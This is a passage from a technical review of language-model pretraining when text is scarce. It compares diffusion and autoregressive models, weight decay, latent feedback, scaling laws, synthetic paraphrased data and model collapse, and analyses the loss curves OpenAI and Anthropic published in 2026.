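*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compares 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. After a single compute-optimal pass over 100 million tokens, the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65, much worse than the autoregressive model's 7.07. But the best autoregressive model stopped improving at 50 epochs with a loss of 3.71, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 at 500 epochs. The estimated value of R*, the constant in the effective-data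 formula, was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same pattern in larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. In their largest run, they trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The diffusion model scored higher on programming tests. They attribute the advantage to predicting tokens in any order, using more computation on each text, and the variety that random masking creates. Diffusion models also overfitted eventually, especially large models on small datasets.

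Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach its best performance. Generating text with a diffusion model can also take 16 to 4,700 times as many operations, depending on the text's length, although a computer can do many of them in parallel.

The compute at which diffusion models overtake also rises steeply with the amount of text. The formula in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* is

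C = 192 U^2.174.

The formula favours diffusion above 4.7 × 10^19 operations for 100 million unique tokens, and above about 1.6 × 10^21 for 500 million. Its largest test used a model with 2.3 billion parameters and 500 million tokens. If the formula held at much larger scales, a run of 10^26 operations would favour diffusion only for datasets of less than about 80 billion tokens. Datasets for some languages and specialised subjects could be that small, but general web text is far larger, and 10 trillion tokens would require over 10^30 operations.

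### How much of the advantage is regularisation

These comparisons used ordinary weight decay for the autoregressive models, although Kim and colleagues found that such models need far more of it on small datasets. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens:

| Type of model | Loss with standard weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
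| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both types and removed the diffusion model's lead. The small remaining difference is weak evidence of which is better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss. The team had also tuned the weight decay for the autoregressive model, so the diffusion model might have improved further with its own settings. Results for models with 140 million and 664 million parameters were similar.

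Another reply, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), attributes most of diffusion models' advantage to the random removal of tokens. In its experiments, autoregressive models could match or exceed diffusion models when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training.

Regularisation probably explains most of the gap between diffusion and autoregressive models, but there is evidence that the order of prediction contributes too. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive*, neither dropout nor masking improved an autoregressive model, but training one on 16 different token orders brought it close to the diffusion model's result. A developer with little text should try strong weight decay first, because it is far cheaper than switching to a diffusion model.

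Ni and colleagues also found that rising loss on new text during pretraining does not always mean a worse model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss on new text eventually rose, but on multiple-choice questions the gap between its loss on wrong and right answers kept widening. This resembles the fine-tuning results in which accuracy improved while loss got worse. Developers who mainly care about such tests may therefore benefit from training past the epoch with the lowest loss.

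### More computation per token

All of these methods need many passes, several models or both. Some designs from 2026 instead increase the model's computation per token. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes each token through a stack of layers, but the lower layers cannot use what the upper layers computed for the previous token. Latent feedback makes this possible by adding the top layer's output for one token to the input for the next.

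This feedback takes almost no extra compute when a model generates text, because the model has already computed the previous token's output. Training is harder because a transformer normally processes all the tokens of a text at once, so developers run the text through the model twice and use the results of the first pass as feedback in the second.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, used the extra passes only in the last quarter of training, which by their schedule adds roughly 28% to the training compute. Their models had 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens, by far the largest dataset in any of these experiments. The models performed about as well as ordinary ones trained on 1.5 times as many tokens, or twice as many when they also processed each prompt two or three times. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer use the previous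 token's results from the same layer and the layers above it. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one trained on 1.38 times as many tokens. It used two passes in the last quarter of training and about 1.1% more compute when generating text. The method also lowered the loss of a 4-billion-parameter model.

Both studies compared their designs with training on more tokens. For a developer who has run out of text, additional epochs are a better comparison. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, made this comparison with models of 60 to 778 million parameters and up to four epochs. Their version uses 20% to 27% more training compute per token, so an ordinary model can make 20% to 27% more passes over the data with the same compute.

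Whether feedback or extra repetition worked better depended on the amount of unique text per parameter. With compute for two ordinary epochs, feedback needed 8% more compute than extra repetition to reach the same loss at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, but 15% to 18% less at 100 and 44% to 48% less at 400. For the same number of epochs, feedback reduced the unique text needed by up to 47%. Most current models have enough text per parameter to benefit. In the team's survey, the median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter.

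These savings apply only if the model's size is fixed. Feedback improved a model about as much as adding 10% to 19% to its parameters, but used as much extra compute as adding 20% to 27%. In every case the team fitted, an ordinary model enlarged to use the same compute reached a loss 0.006 to 0.012 lower than the model with feedback. Latent feedback is therefore mainly useful to developers who want to keep a model small and cheap to run.

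### Scaling laws that couple model and data

The Chinchilla law adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it predicts that doubling the text lowers the loss equally for small and large models. Xu and colleagues found that this is wrong for repeated data, where reducing the amount of unique text hurt large models more than small ones. They proposed a law with five constants, called SoftQ, in which model size and data interact. It predicted the results of their runs and those of Kim and colleagues better than the Chinchilla and effective-data laws did.

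Huang and colleagues use a law with the same property, which for an ordinary transformer is

L = E + [(A/N^α)^q + (B/D′^β)^q]^(1/q),

where D′ is effective data. If q is 1, this is the usual sum. Their fitted q was 3.75, which makes the larger term dominate. Suppose that the data term is 1 and the model term is 0.5. An infinitely large model would remove 0.5 from the loss under the ordinary sum, but only about 0.02 under the coupled law. A developer who is short of text would thus gain much less from a larger model than the Chinchilla law suggests.

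The coupled form may also partly explain why loss approached its limit so quickly in Kim and colleagues' experiments. When data is the main constraint, the part of the loss that a larger model can remove falls as N^(−αq) instead of N^(−α). With Huang and colleagues' constants, the exponent rises from 0.11 to 0.42, still well below the 1.02 that Kim and colleagues measured.

Huang and colleagues also provide evidence that heavily trained models tolerate more epochs. Chai and Xiong had found the same, though without using weight decay, while Qin and colleagues had inferred the opposite. Huang and colleagues tuned weight decay for every model size and dataset, and found that R* rises with unique text per parameter, from about 7 at 20 tokens per parameter to 15 at 100 and 27 at 400. By their formula, four epochs are worth 3.4 epochs of fresh text at 20 tokens per parameter and 3.8 at 400. None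 of their runs, which lasted at most four epochs, overfitted. This makes it more likely that current models, which train on hundreds of tokens per parameter, can train for at least four epochs on the same text with little loss, but it doesn't show how much further repetition would help.

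## Spending compute to generate additional text

A developer who runs out of text can use a language model to write more. Small models have improved a good deal by training on such text, but in most published experiments the model that wrote it had been trained on far more text than the small model was.

### What each kind of text can add

A repeated document contains the same tokens every time, so a second pass only helps a model learn what it missed in the first. A paraphrase presents the same content in other words or another format. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence on the history of the Delphi method becomes a question and answer about the method's origin. An ideal paraphrase adds no facts but gives the model being trained another way to learn the existing ones. In practice, the model that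 writes the paraphrase also adds its own stylistic habits and some new claims, true or false.

A model can also write new documents from a list of topics. The content comes from what that model learned in training, which may include information missing from the developer's corpus. If the model was trained only on that corpus, its output cannot contain more information about the world than the corpus does, unless another source adds some, such as a program that checks generated answers. The output can still be useful, because a model never learns everything in its training text.

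### The Compute-Data laws

Qin and colleagues fitted a single law to repetition and paraphrasing. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, and added up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased tokens. For the paraphrases, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, as questions, mathematical problems, lists of frequently asked questions or tables. Their Compute-Data law is

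L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + ηX)^β,

where X is the number of added tokens and η is their effectiveness, meaning the average value of an added token relative to a fresh one. With r = X/U, the effectiveness is

η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*)).

For repetition, r is the number of extra epochs, and this is the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. R* is the most that added text can be worth, in multiples of the original dataset. The fitted R* varies as (U/N)^−0.42 N^−0.41 for repetition and as (U/N)^−1.52 N^−1.30 for paraphrases, so paraphrases lose value much faster than repeats as models and datasets grow. The table gives values calculated from the fitted constants at 20 unique tokens per parameter.

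| Parameters | Repeats: η at r = 1 | η at r = 8 | R* | Paraphrases: η at r = 1 | η at r = 8 | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.96 | 0.76 | 14 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 35 |
| 190 million | 0.93 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| 600 million | 0.88 | 0.43 | 4.0 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.7 |

The two methods have equal limits at about 94 million parameters. Allowing for uncertainty in the fit, paraphrasing is clearly better below 50 million and repetition above 190 million. Paraphrasing remains competitive in larger models when text is very scarce. At 600 million parameters, repetition is clearly better only above about 8 unique tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more with at least 80 tokens per parameter, but 7 billion is more than ten times the size of their largest model.

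These results do not include the compute used to write the paraphrases. Writing one token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 billion operations, roughly as many as training a 600-million-parameter model on that token. For a 30-million-parameter model, writing the token takes about 19 times as many operations as training on it. Leaving out this compute therefore favors paraphrasing most for small models, which is also where paraphrasing looks best. A developer can reduce the writing compute per model by training several models on the same paraphrases.

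### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound runs

For a model of fixed size, the law gives three reference levels of loss:

- one pass over the unique text: E + A/N^α + B/U^β;
- unlimited added text: E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R*)]^β;
- unlimited fresh text: E + A/N^α.

A run is compute-bound while its loss is between the first and second levels, because more repeats or paraphrases still lower the loss. When the loss reaches the second level, the run becomes data-bound, and only more unique text lowers the loss further. At the third level, the run is model-bound, and only a larger model can improve it.

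With the fitted constants, a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion unique tokens has a loss of 2.71 after one pass. Unlimited repetition could lower the loss to 2.36, unlimited paraphrasing to 2.56, and unlimited fresh text to 2.02. The compute-bound range narrows as the model or the number of tokens per parameter grows, because R* falls.

These labels are narrow, because a developer whose run is data-bound in this sense can still use compute to train a larger model or an ensemble. The Compute-Data law extends the effective-data law and, like it, cannot describe overfitting.

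### Does more text per parameter make repeats less valuable?

The negative exponent on U/N matters a great deal for current models, which train on hundreds of tokens per parameter. It conflicts with the rise that Chai and Xiong measured for repeats. They attribute the difference partly to inferring values from a fitted law. Fitting an effective-data law to all their own runs required a data exponent β of 1.04, while fitting only the single-epoch runs gave 0.19.

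Qin and colleagues' fit shows signs of the same weakness. They dropped the 15 worst-fitting of their 356 runs and got a β of 0.44. Dropping none would have given 0.30, and dropping 30 would have given 0.48. The typical error for single-epoch runs is about 4%, or 0.1 at a loss of 2.7. In the 12-billion-token example, an error of that size changes the inferred amount of data by at least a quarter.

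Some evidence supports them. Removing the dependence on tokens per parameter raised the law's typical error on left-out runs from 2.0% to 2.5%. But their tuning of weight decay probably does not explain the conflict, because Huang and colleagues also tuned it and still found a rise. On balance, the evidence favours a rise for repeats. The steep fall for paraphrases was inferred in the same way, and it should be measured directly before anyone relies on it for large models.

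### Rephrasing when real text is plentiful

Rephrased text can be useful even when a developer has not run out of original text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages from Common Crawl in clear, encyclopedic English or as questions and answers. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on the original pages, but at larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than the original pages alone.

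In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was around 30%, and high shares hurt performance more in larger models. The original pages were unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from cleaning them up, which a good filter could partly do.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a stronger comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half from rewritten educational web pages and half from original pages, and compared the results with those from training on DCLM, a carefully filtered web dataset. The table shows average scores on 12 tests.

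| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Educational web pages, unchanged | 11.8 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| DCLM | 13.8 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Rewritten as frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Rewritten as mathematical problems | 15.3 |

Training on plain rewrites gave better results than training on the source pages, but worse results than training on better-selected ordinary text. Only rewrites that changed the format outperformed the better-selected text. The tests include mathematical word problems and questions about tables, so some of the advantage of the two best formats may come from practice at similar tasks.

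Text written largely from scratch has a weaker record. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbook chapters from topics found in Common Crawl. Training on these chapters alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web pages, and for small models and datasets, the best share of them in the training data was often below 5%. *It's All Training* (2026) reports much better results for SYNTH, a fully generated dataset based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat the same model trained on web text by more than 10 points, even after the web-trained model was further trained to answer questions. But in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM.

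### Rephrasing when real text is scarce

These experiments had enough real text to avoid much repetition. For a developer with limited data, the more relevant baseline is a model that already repeats its text the best number of times. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with 300-million-parameter models and 200 million tokens of web text. The baseline, with weight decay and the number of epochs both tuned, reached a loss of 3.55 on new web text.

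An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote each document 32 times. Mixing these paraphrases into the training data lowered the loss to 3.41, as much as having 1.48 times the original text would have. The paraphrases came to about 3.7 billion tokens, so it took nearly 40 generated tokens to match the benefit of one extra real token. The best mixtures contained far more generated text than the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend, at least 75% in some cases, probably because the alternative was to repeat the real text even more often.

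The team got more from the same number of generations by joining them into long documents. The gain rose to 1.64 times when they placed all the paraphrases of a page before the original, and to 1.80 times when they split each page into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each next piece follows from the preceding text. All three methods also improved ensembles, lowering their estimated limit by at least 0.12.

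Yu and Xiong report larger gains. They gave each model a tenth of its compute-optimal amount of text, or about two tokens per parameter. A 1-billion-parameter generator rephrased and reformatted this text. They trained the generator with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source, and usefulness to the model at its current stage of training. Whenever the model stopped improving, they updated the generator and added a new batch of generated text. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on nine tests.

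| Parameters and unique tokens | Repetition only | With generated text | Fresh text, same training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million; 0.8 billion | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 1.1 billion; 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion; 4 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

By this measure, generated text made the same documents worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition did. This advantage also grew with the amount of text per parameter. For the 400-million-parameter model, it rose from 3.4 times with 0.4 billion unique tokens to 8.6 times with 1.2 billion. The Compute-Data law has the opposite trend, but it describes loss and applies to a generator without such training.

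The results for the larger models do not show that generated text is better than fresh text in general. The usefulness reward used FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks, and this brought in outside information about what kind of text to write. The 2-billion-parameter model beat the model trained on fresh text by 5.6 points on a test of common-sense questions but trailed it by 2.6 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage. The generated questions and answers probably helped most on tests with a similar format.

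The extra training raised the share of the generator's reformatted texts that were both on topic and correct according to the source from 35% to 96%. Without the faithfulness reward, the 400-million-parameter model closed 39% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, instead of 79%.

### How much comes from a stronger generator

The Llama family that Kim and colleagues used to generate text was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as their student model. Some of the improvement could therefore come from knowledge in the generator's much larger training data. A frontier developer whose best generator has already been trained on the whole available corpus would not get that part of the improvement.

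Experiments with generators of different sizes suggest that the gain does not come mainly from the generator's knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator with 1 billion parameters did better than one with 270 million, but one with 27 billion did no better than the one with 1 billion. This held for most of the larger students they tested, up to 6.2 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, while one with 70 billion did no better than the one with 8 billion and sometimes did worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, also reports that a generator's general quality does not predict the quality of its paraphrases. If students mainly absorbed the generator's knowledge, larger generators should have helped more. But this evidence is indirect, because even the small generators had learned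 from much more text than the students.

Kim and colleagues also point out that a student model five times as large gained more from the same generator, although it had less to learn from it. They cite an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved its answers on a factual task by training on paraphrases it had written, though that model had already learned from trillions of tokens.

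The clearest gain without outside help still comes from the same group's 2025 work, in which a student outperformed a teacher of its own size. But this gain does not add to the gain from ensembling. An ensemble of such students had an estimated limit of 3.32, compared with 3.31 for an ensemble of ordinary models. None of these studies trained a capable paraphrasing model from scratch on the same limited corpus as the student, which would separate gains that depend on outside help from those that do not.

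### Artificial patterns before language

Some training data can be generated without a language model. In pre-pretraining, developers first train a model on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets or grids of cells that change according to a rule, and then on ordinary text. They hope the model will learn general skills, such as tracking relationships between distant parts of a sequence, without using up scarce text.

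Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026). They first reproduced an earlier result, in which pre-pretraining on cell grids lowered a 400-million-parameter model's perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed only the scale of the token embeddings' random initial values. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0%, and the difference between training with and without pre-pretraining disappeared.

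The team then gave both methods the same total compute. With only 100 million tokens of real text, spending any of the budget on artificial data gave a higher loss than making more passes over the text. With plentiful text, no kind of pre-pretraining significantly lowered the loss at any of three budgets, or for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. The scarce-text test was fairly mild, because its budget of 10^18 operations allowed only two to three passes for models of the best size, and text repeated that few times is still nearly as good as new text.

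Pre-pretraining did help when it used extra compute on top of a full run on 50 or 100 million real tokens, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. Forgetting may be one reason, since models quickly got worse at the artificial patterns once ordinary training began. Mixing the patterns into every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text.

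### Generated text in released models

Developers already use generated text at the scale of trillions of tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn proportionally from a mix that is about two-fifths generated text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 12.5-trillion-token corpus that includes generated questions and answers. About 70% of the corpus comes from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, mentions text written by stronger open models and by the company's own models.

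These reports show that developers consider generated text worth the compute. None compares the final model with one trained on the same real text alone, so they don't show how much the generated text helped.

### Model collapse

The main objection to generated text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models produce text that is less and less like real data. Rare patterns disappear first, because generators produce them too infrequently, and later output becomes narrow and repetitive. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a stronger theoretical result, in which a training set containing even 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as the set grows.

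The usual reply is that collapse depends on replacing real data. A simple case shows why. Suppose that each model estimates only the mean of a population with variance σ², starting from n real samples, and then generates n samples for the next model. If every model sees only its predecessor's samples, each generation adds an independent error with variance σ²/n, and after T generations the total is Tσ²/n. If each model instead trains on all the samples so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the data in generation t. The total error is then

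(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n, even though the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) makes the related point that a lasting share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

In the same example, the error stays bounded but never falls below σ²/n, the level that the real samples alone allow. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "collapse" means. Keeping the real data stops models from getting steadily worse, but the stronger result concerns whether generated data can keep improving them. New real data helps with both. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight newly collected real data needs in each round to prevent collapse, and *Model non-collapse* (2025) proves that some estimates avoid it if every batch has a lasting chance of including real samples.

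Paraphrasing is also less risky than this example because each text starts from a real document, not just from patterns the generator has learned. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration with rephrased text, and their fitted curves put the lowest achievable loss for every mixture below that for web pages alone. The generated textbooks, however, showed some of the harm that theories of collapse predict. Even faithful paraphrases may lose some variety, since Yu and Xiong found that theirs were somewhat more predictable than the original pages.

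Kang and colleagues tested only one round of generation, so their experiments do not measure the effects of several rounds. Developers now train released models on text from models that may have learned from generated text. Even a developer that keeps its original corpus can collect new web pages that other models wrote.

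## What published data on frontier models show

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as developers knew it would end, because computing power was still growing but there was only one internet to train on. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar conclusion in the latest AI100 report, which a panel of experts writes for Stanford University every five years. The panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021, but it believes that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the largest models has become too expensive. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

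Until recently, outsiders had little evidence to test such claims because the leading developers kept their models' losses secret. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. The figures rule out a general plateau in pretraining, but they are much weaker evidence of whether either company is short of text.

### OpenAI's loss series

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5. A base model is a model after pretraining but before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the intelligence in AI systems comes from training a good predictor of text, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He therefore wants developers to compare losses and use them as one basis for limits on development.

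OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss used throughout the earlier sections. It measures this on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. The practice is at least as old as GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted that model's final loss on internal code shortly after the run began, using smaller runs with up to 10,000 times less compute and the formula

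L = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute and c is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The prediction was very accurate.

The table's early values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the later ones come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The last column is a score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

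| OpenAI model | Released | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | | 0.732 | |

These losses are not comparable with the values near 2 in the Chinchilla calculations. They are much lower because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. If OpenAI averages over tokens in the usual way, GPT-4 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra assigns it 47%.

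Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the middle of the series, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. A chart of the models OpenAI had released when Sutskever gave his talk would have supported what he said.

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o or a close relative. A flat loss curve can therefore be misleading, since a company that keeps reusing a base model will have one whether or not further pretraining would help. GPT-4.5 was a larger model with a clearly lower loss, so OpenAI could evidently still improve its base models in early 2025. But most of its progress at the time came from other sources. o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 in capability despite having a higher loss.

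Capabilities improved faster during the flat stretch. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines on four measures of progress and found an acceleration in three, beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. On those three measures, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Much of the speed-up came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly considers pretraining to have been boring but never stalled during this period, while reinforcement learning received most of the attention.

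### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the OpenAI series for the evaluation group METR. They excluded the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released ones, estimating from the data where the lines meet. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index did not accelerate nearly as much.

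The factor of seven depends on what counts as the earlier trend. At the first line's rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.08 between 2022 and the break, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for that much. The first line therefore averages one large early improvement with a long period of almost none. From GPT-4.5, the best base model OpenAI had released by early 2025, to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or about 0.066 a year. That is three times the earlier pace, a marked acceleration but much smaller than sevenfold.

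In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers an explanation that fits this second comparison, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date matches the break in METR's chart. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's base model followed five to six months later, which leaves enough time for another large run, as outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. OpenAI could then have solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and used compute that it previously couldn't use well. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

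Pretraining research itself may instead have become faster, in which case the steep line should continue. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026, METR's steeper line reaches that range in February or March 2027. At the slower pace measured from GPT-4.5, OpenAI would reach it between May and September, or later if part of the recent fall was a one-off.

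### Could the measurement explain the curve?

Several people have questioned whether the shape of OpenAI's curve is real, and Mowshowitz mentions tokenisers as a possible problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser, and GPT-4o introduced another with about twice as many distinct tokens. A larger vocabulary can split the same code into fewer, longer pieces that are each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. If the new tokeniser needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a loss of 0.904 per new token would correspond to about 0.86 per old token, and GPT-4o would have been a clear improvement on GPT-4. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. An uncorrected change would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it would not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again.

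The philosopher Toby Ord noted that the test consists of code and that developers have trained recent models on more code, so the models may have improved at predicting code without improving as much at predicting other text. Developers also give code extra weight and repeat it more than web pages, as seen in the open models. A falling loss on code could therefore come from a change in the data mixture instead of more or better text overall.

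Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured them on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenisers. Models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well, and his main result barely changed with the kind of text. That makes Ord's concern less serious, though agreement was weaker between individual datasets than between the broad mixtures, and OpenAI's test set is a single company's codebase.

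His results also show that the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year for a given pretraining loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Roughly half of the improvement in open models thus came with lower pretraining loss, which kept falling during this period.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. The small size adds error to each value, but much of the error should cancel when models are compared on the same code, and a fall of 0.149 since GPT-4 is too large to attribute to this error. Using a fixed dataset also does not rule out the possibility that OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, which would make that code unusually easy for related models to predict. Anthropic's figures are useful here because they come from a different company and different data.

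### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to Pachocki with the same kind of series for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. The values below come from 机器之心. The article dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September 2026 in one place, but Anthropic announced and released it on 9 November, so the table uses the later date. Only the shapes of the Anthropic and OpenAI curves can be compared, because the losses are in different units and, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company uses its own data.

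| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
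| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss also stopped improving from mid-2024 to early 2025, when three successive Sonnet models had the same loss. Their capability score still rose by more than 10 points. So around the time of Sutskever's talk, both companies' released models showed little or no progress in pretraining. Both companies have since reached much lower losses.

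Anthropic's released models hardly support 机器之心's description of the company's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Their loss fell by about 0.021 a year from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, and by about 0.022 a year between April and November 2026. The unreleased models' loss fell faster, by 0.013 in three months, more than twice the long-run pace. But three closely spaced models are weak evidence of a trend, and adding them to the end of a curve of released models would exaggerate the acceleration, because a company has a model for some time before releasing it.

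This contrast supports gw's account of OpenAI. Between March 2023 and November 2026, loss fell by 16% for OpenAI's released models and by 24% for Anthropic's. Anthropic had achieved more than four fifths of its reduction by April 2026, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's came after GPT-5.2. A general advance that made pretraining research several times faster everywhere should have sped up both companies' progress at about the same time. A delayed scale-up at OpenAI is a simpler explanation, although the recent unreleased Claude models leave room for some real acceleration as well.

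### Progress with less than 10^26 operations

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to 机器之心, he said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, many of them far fewer, including models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

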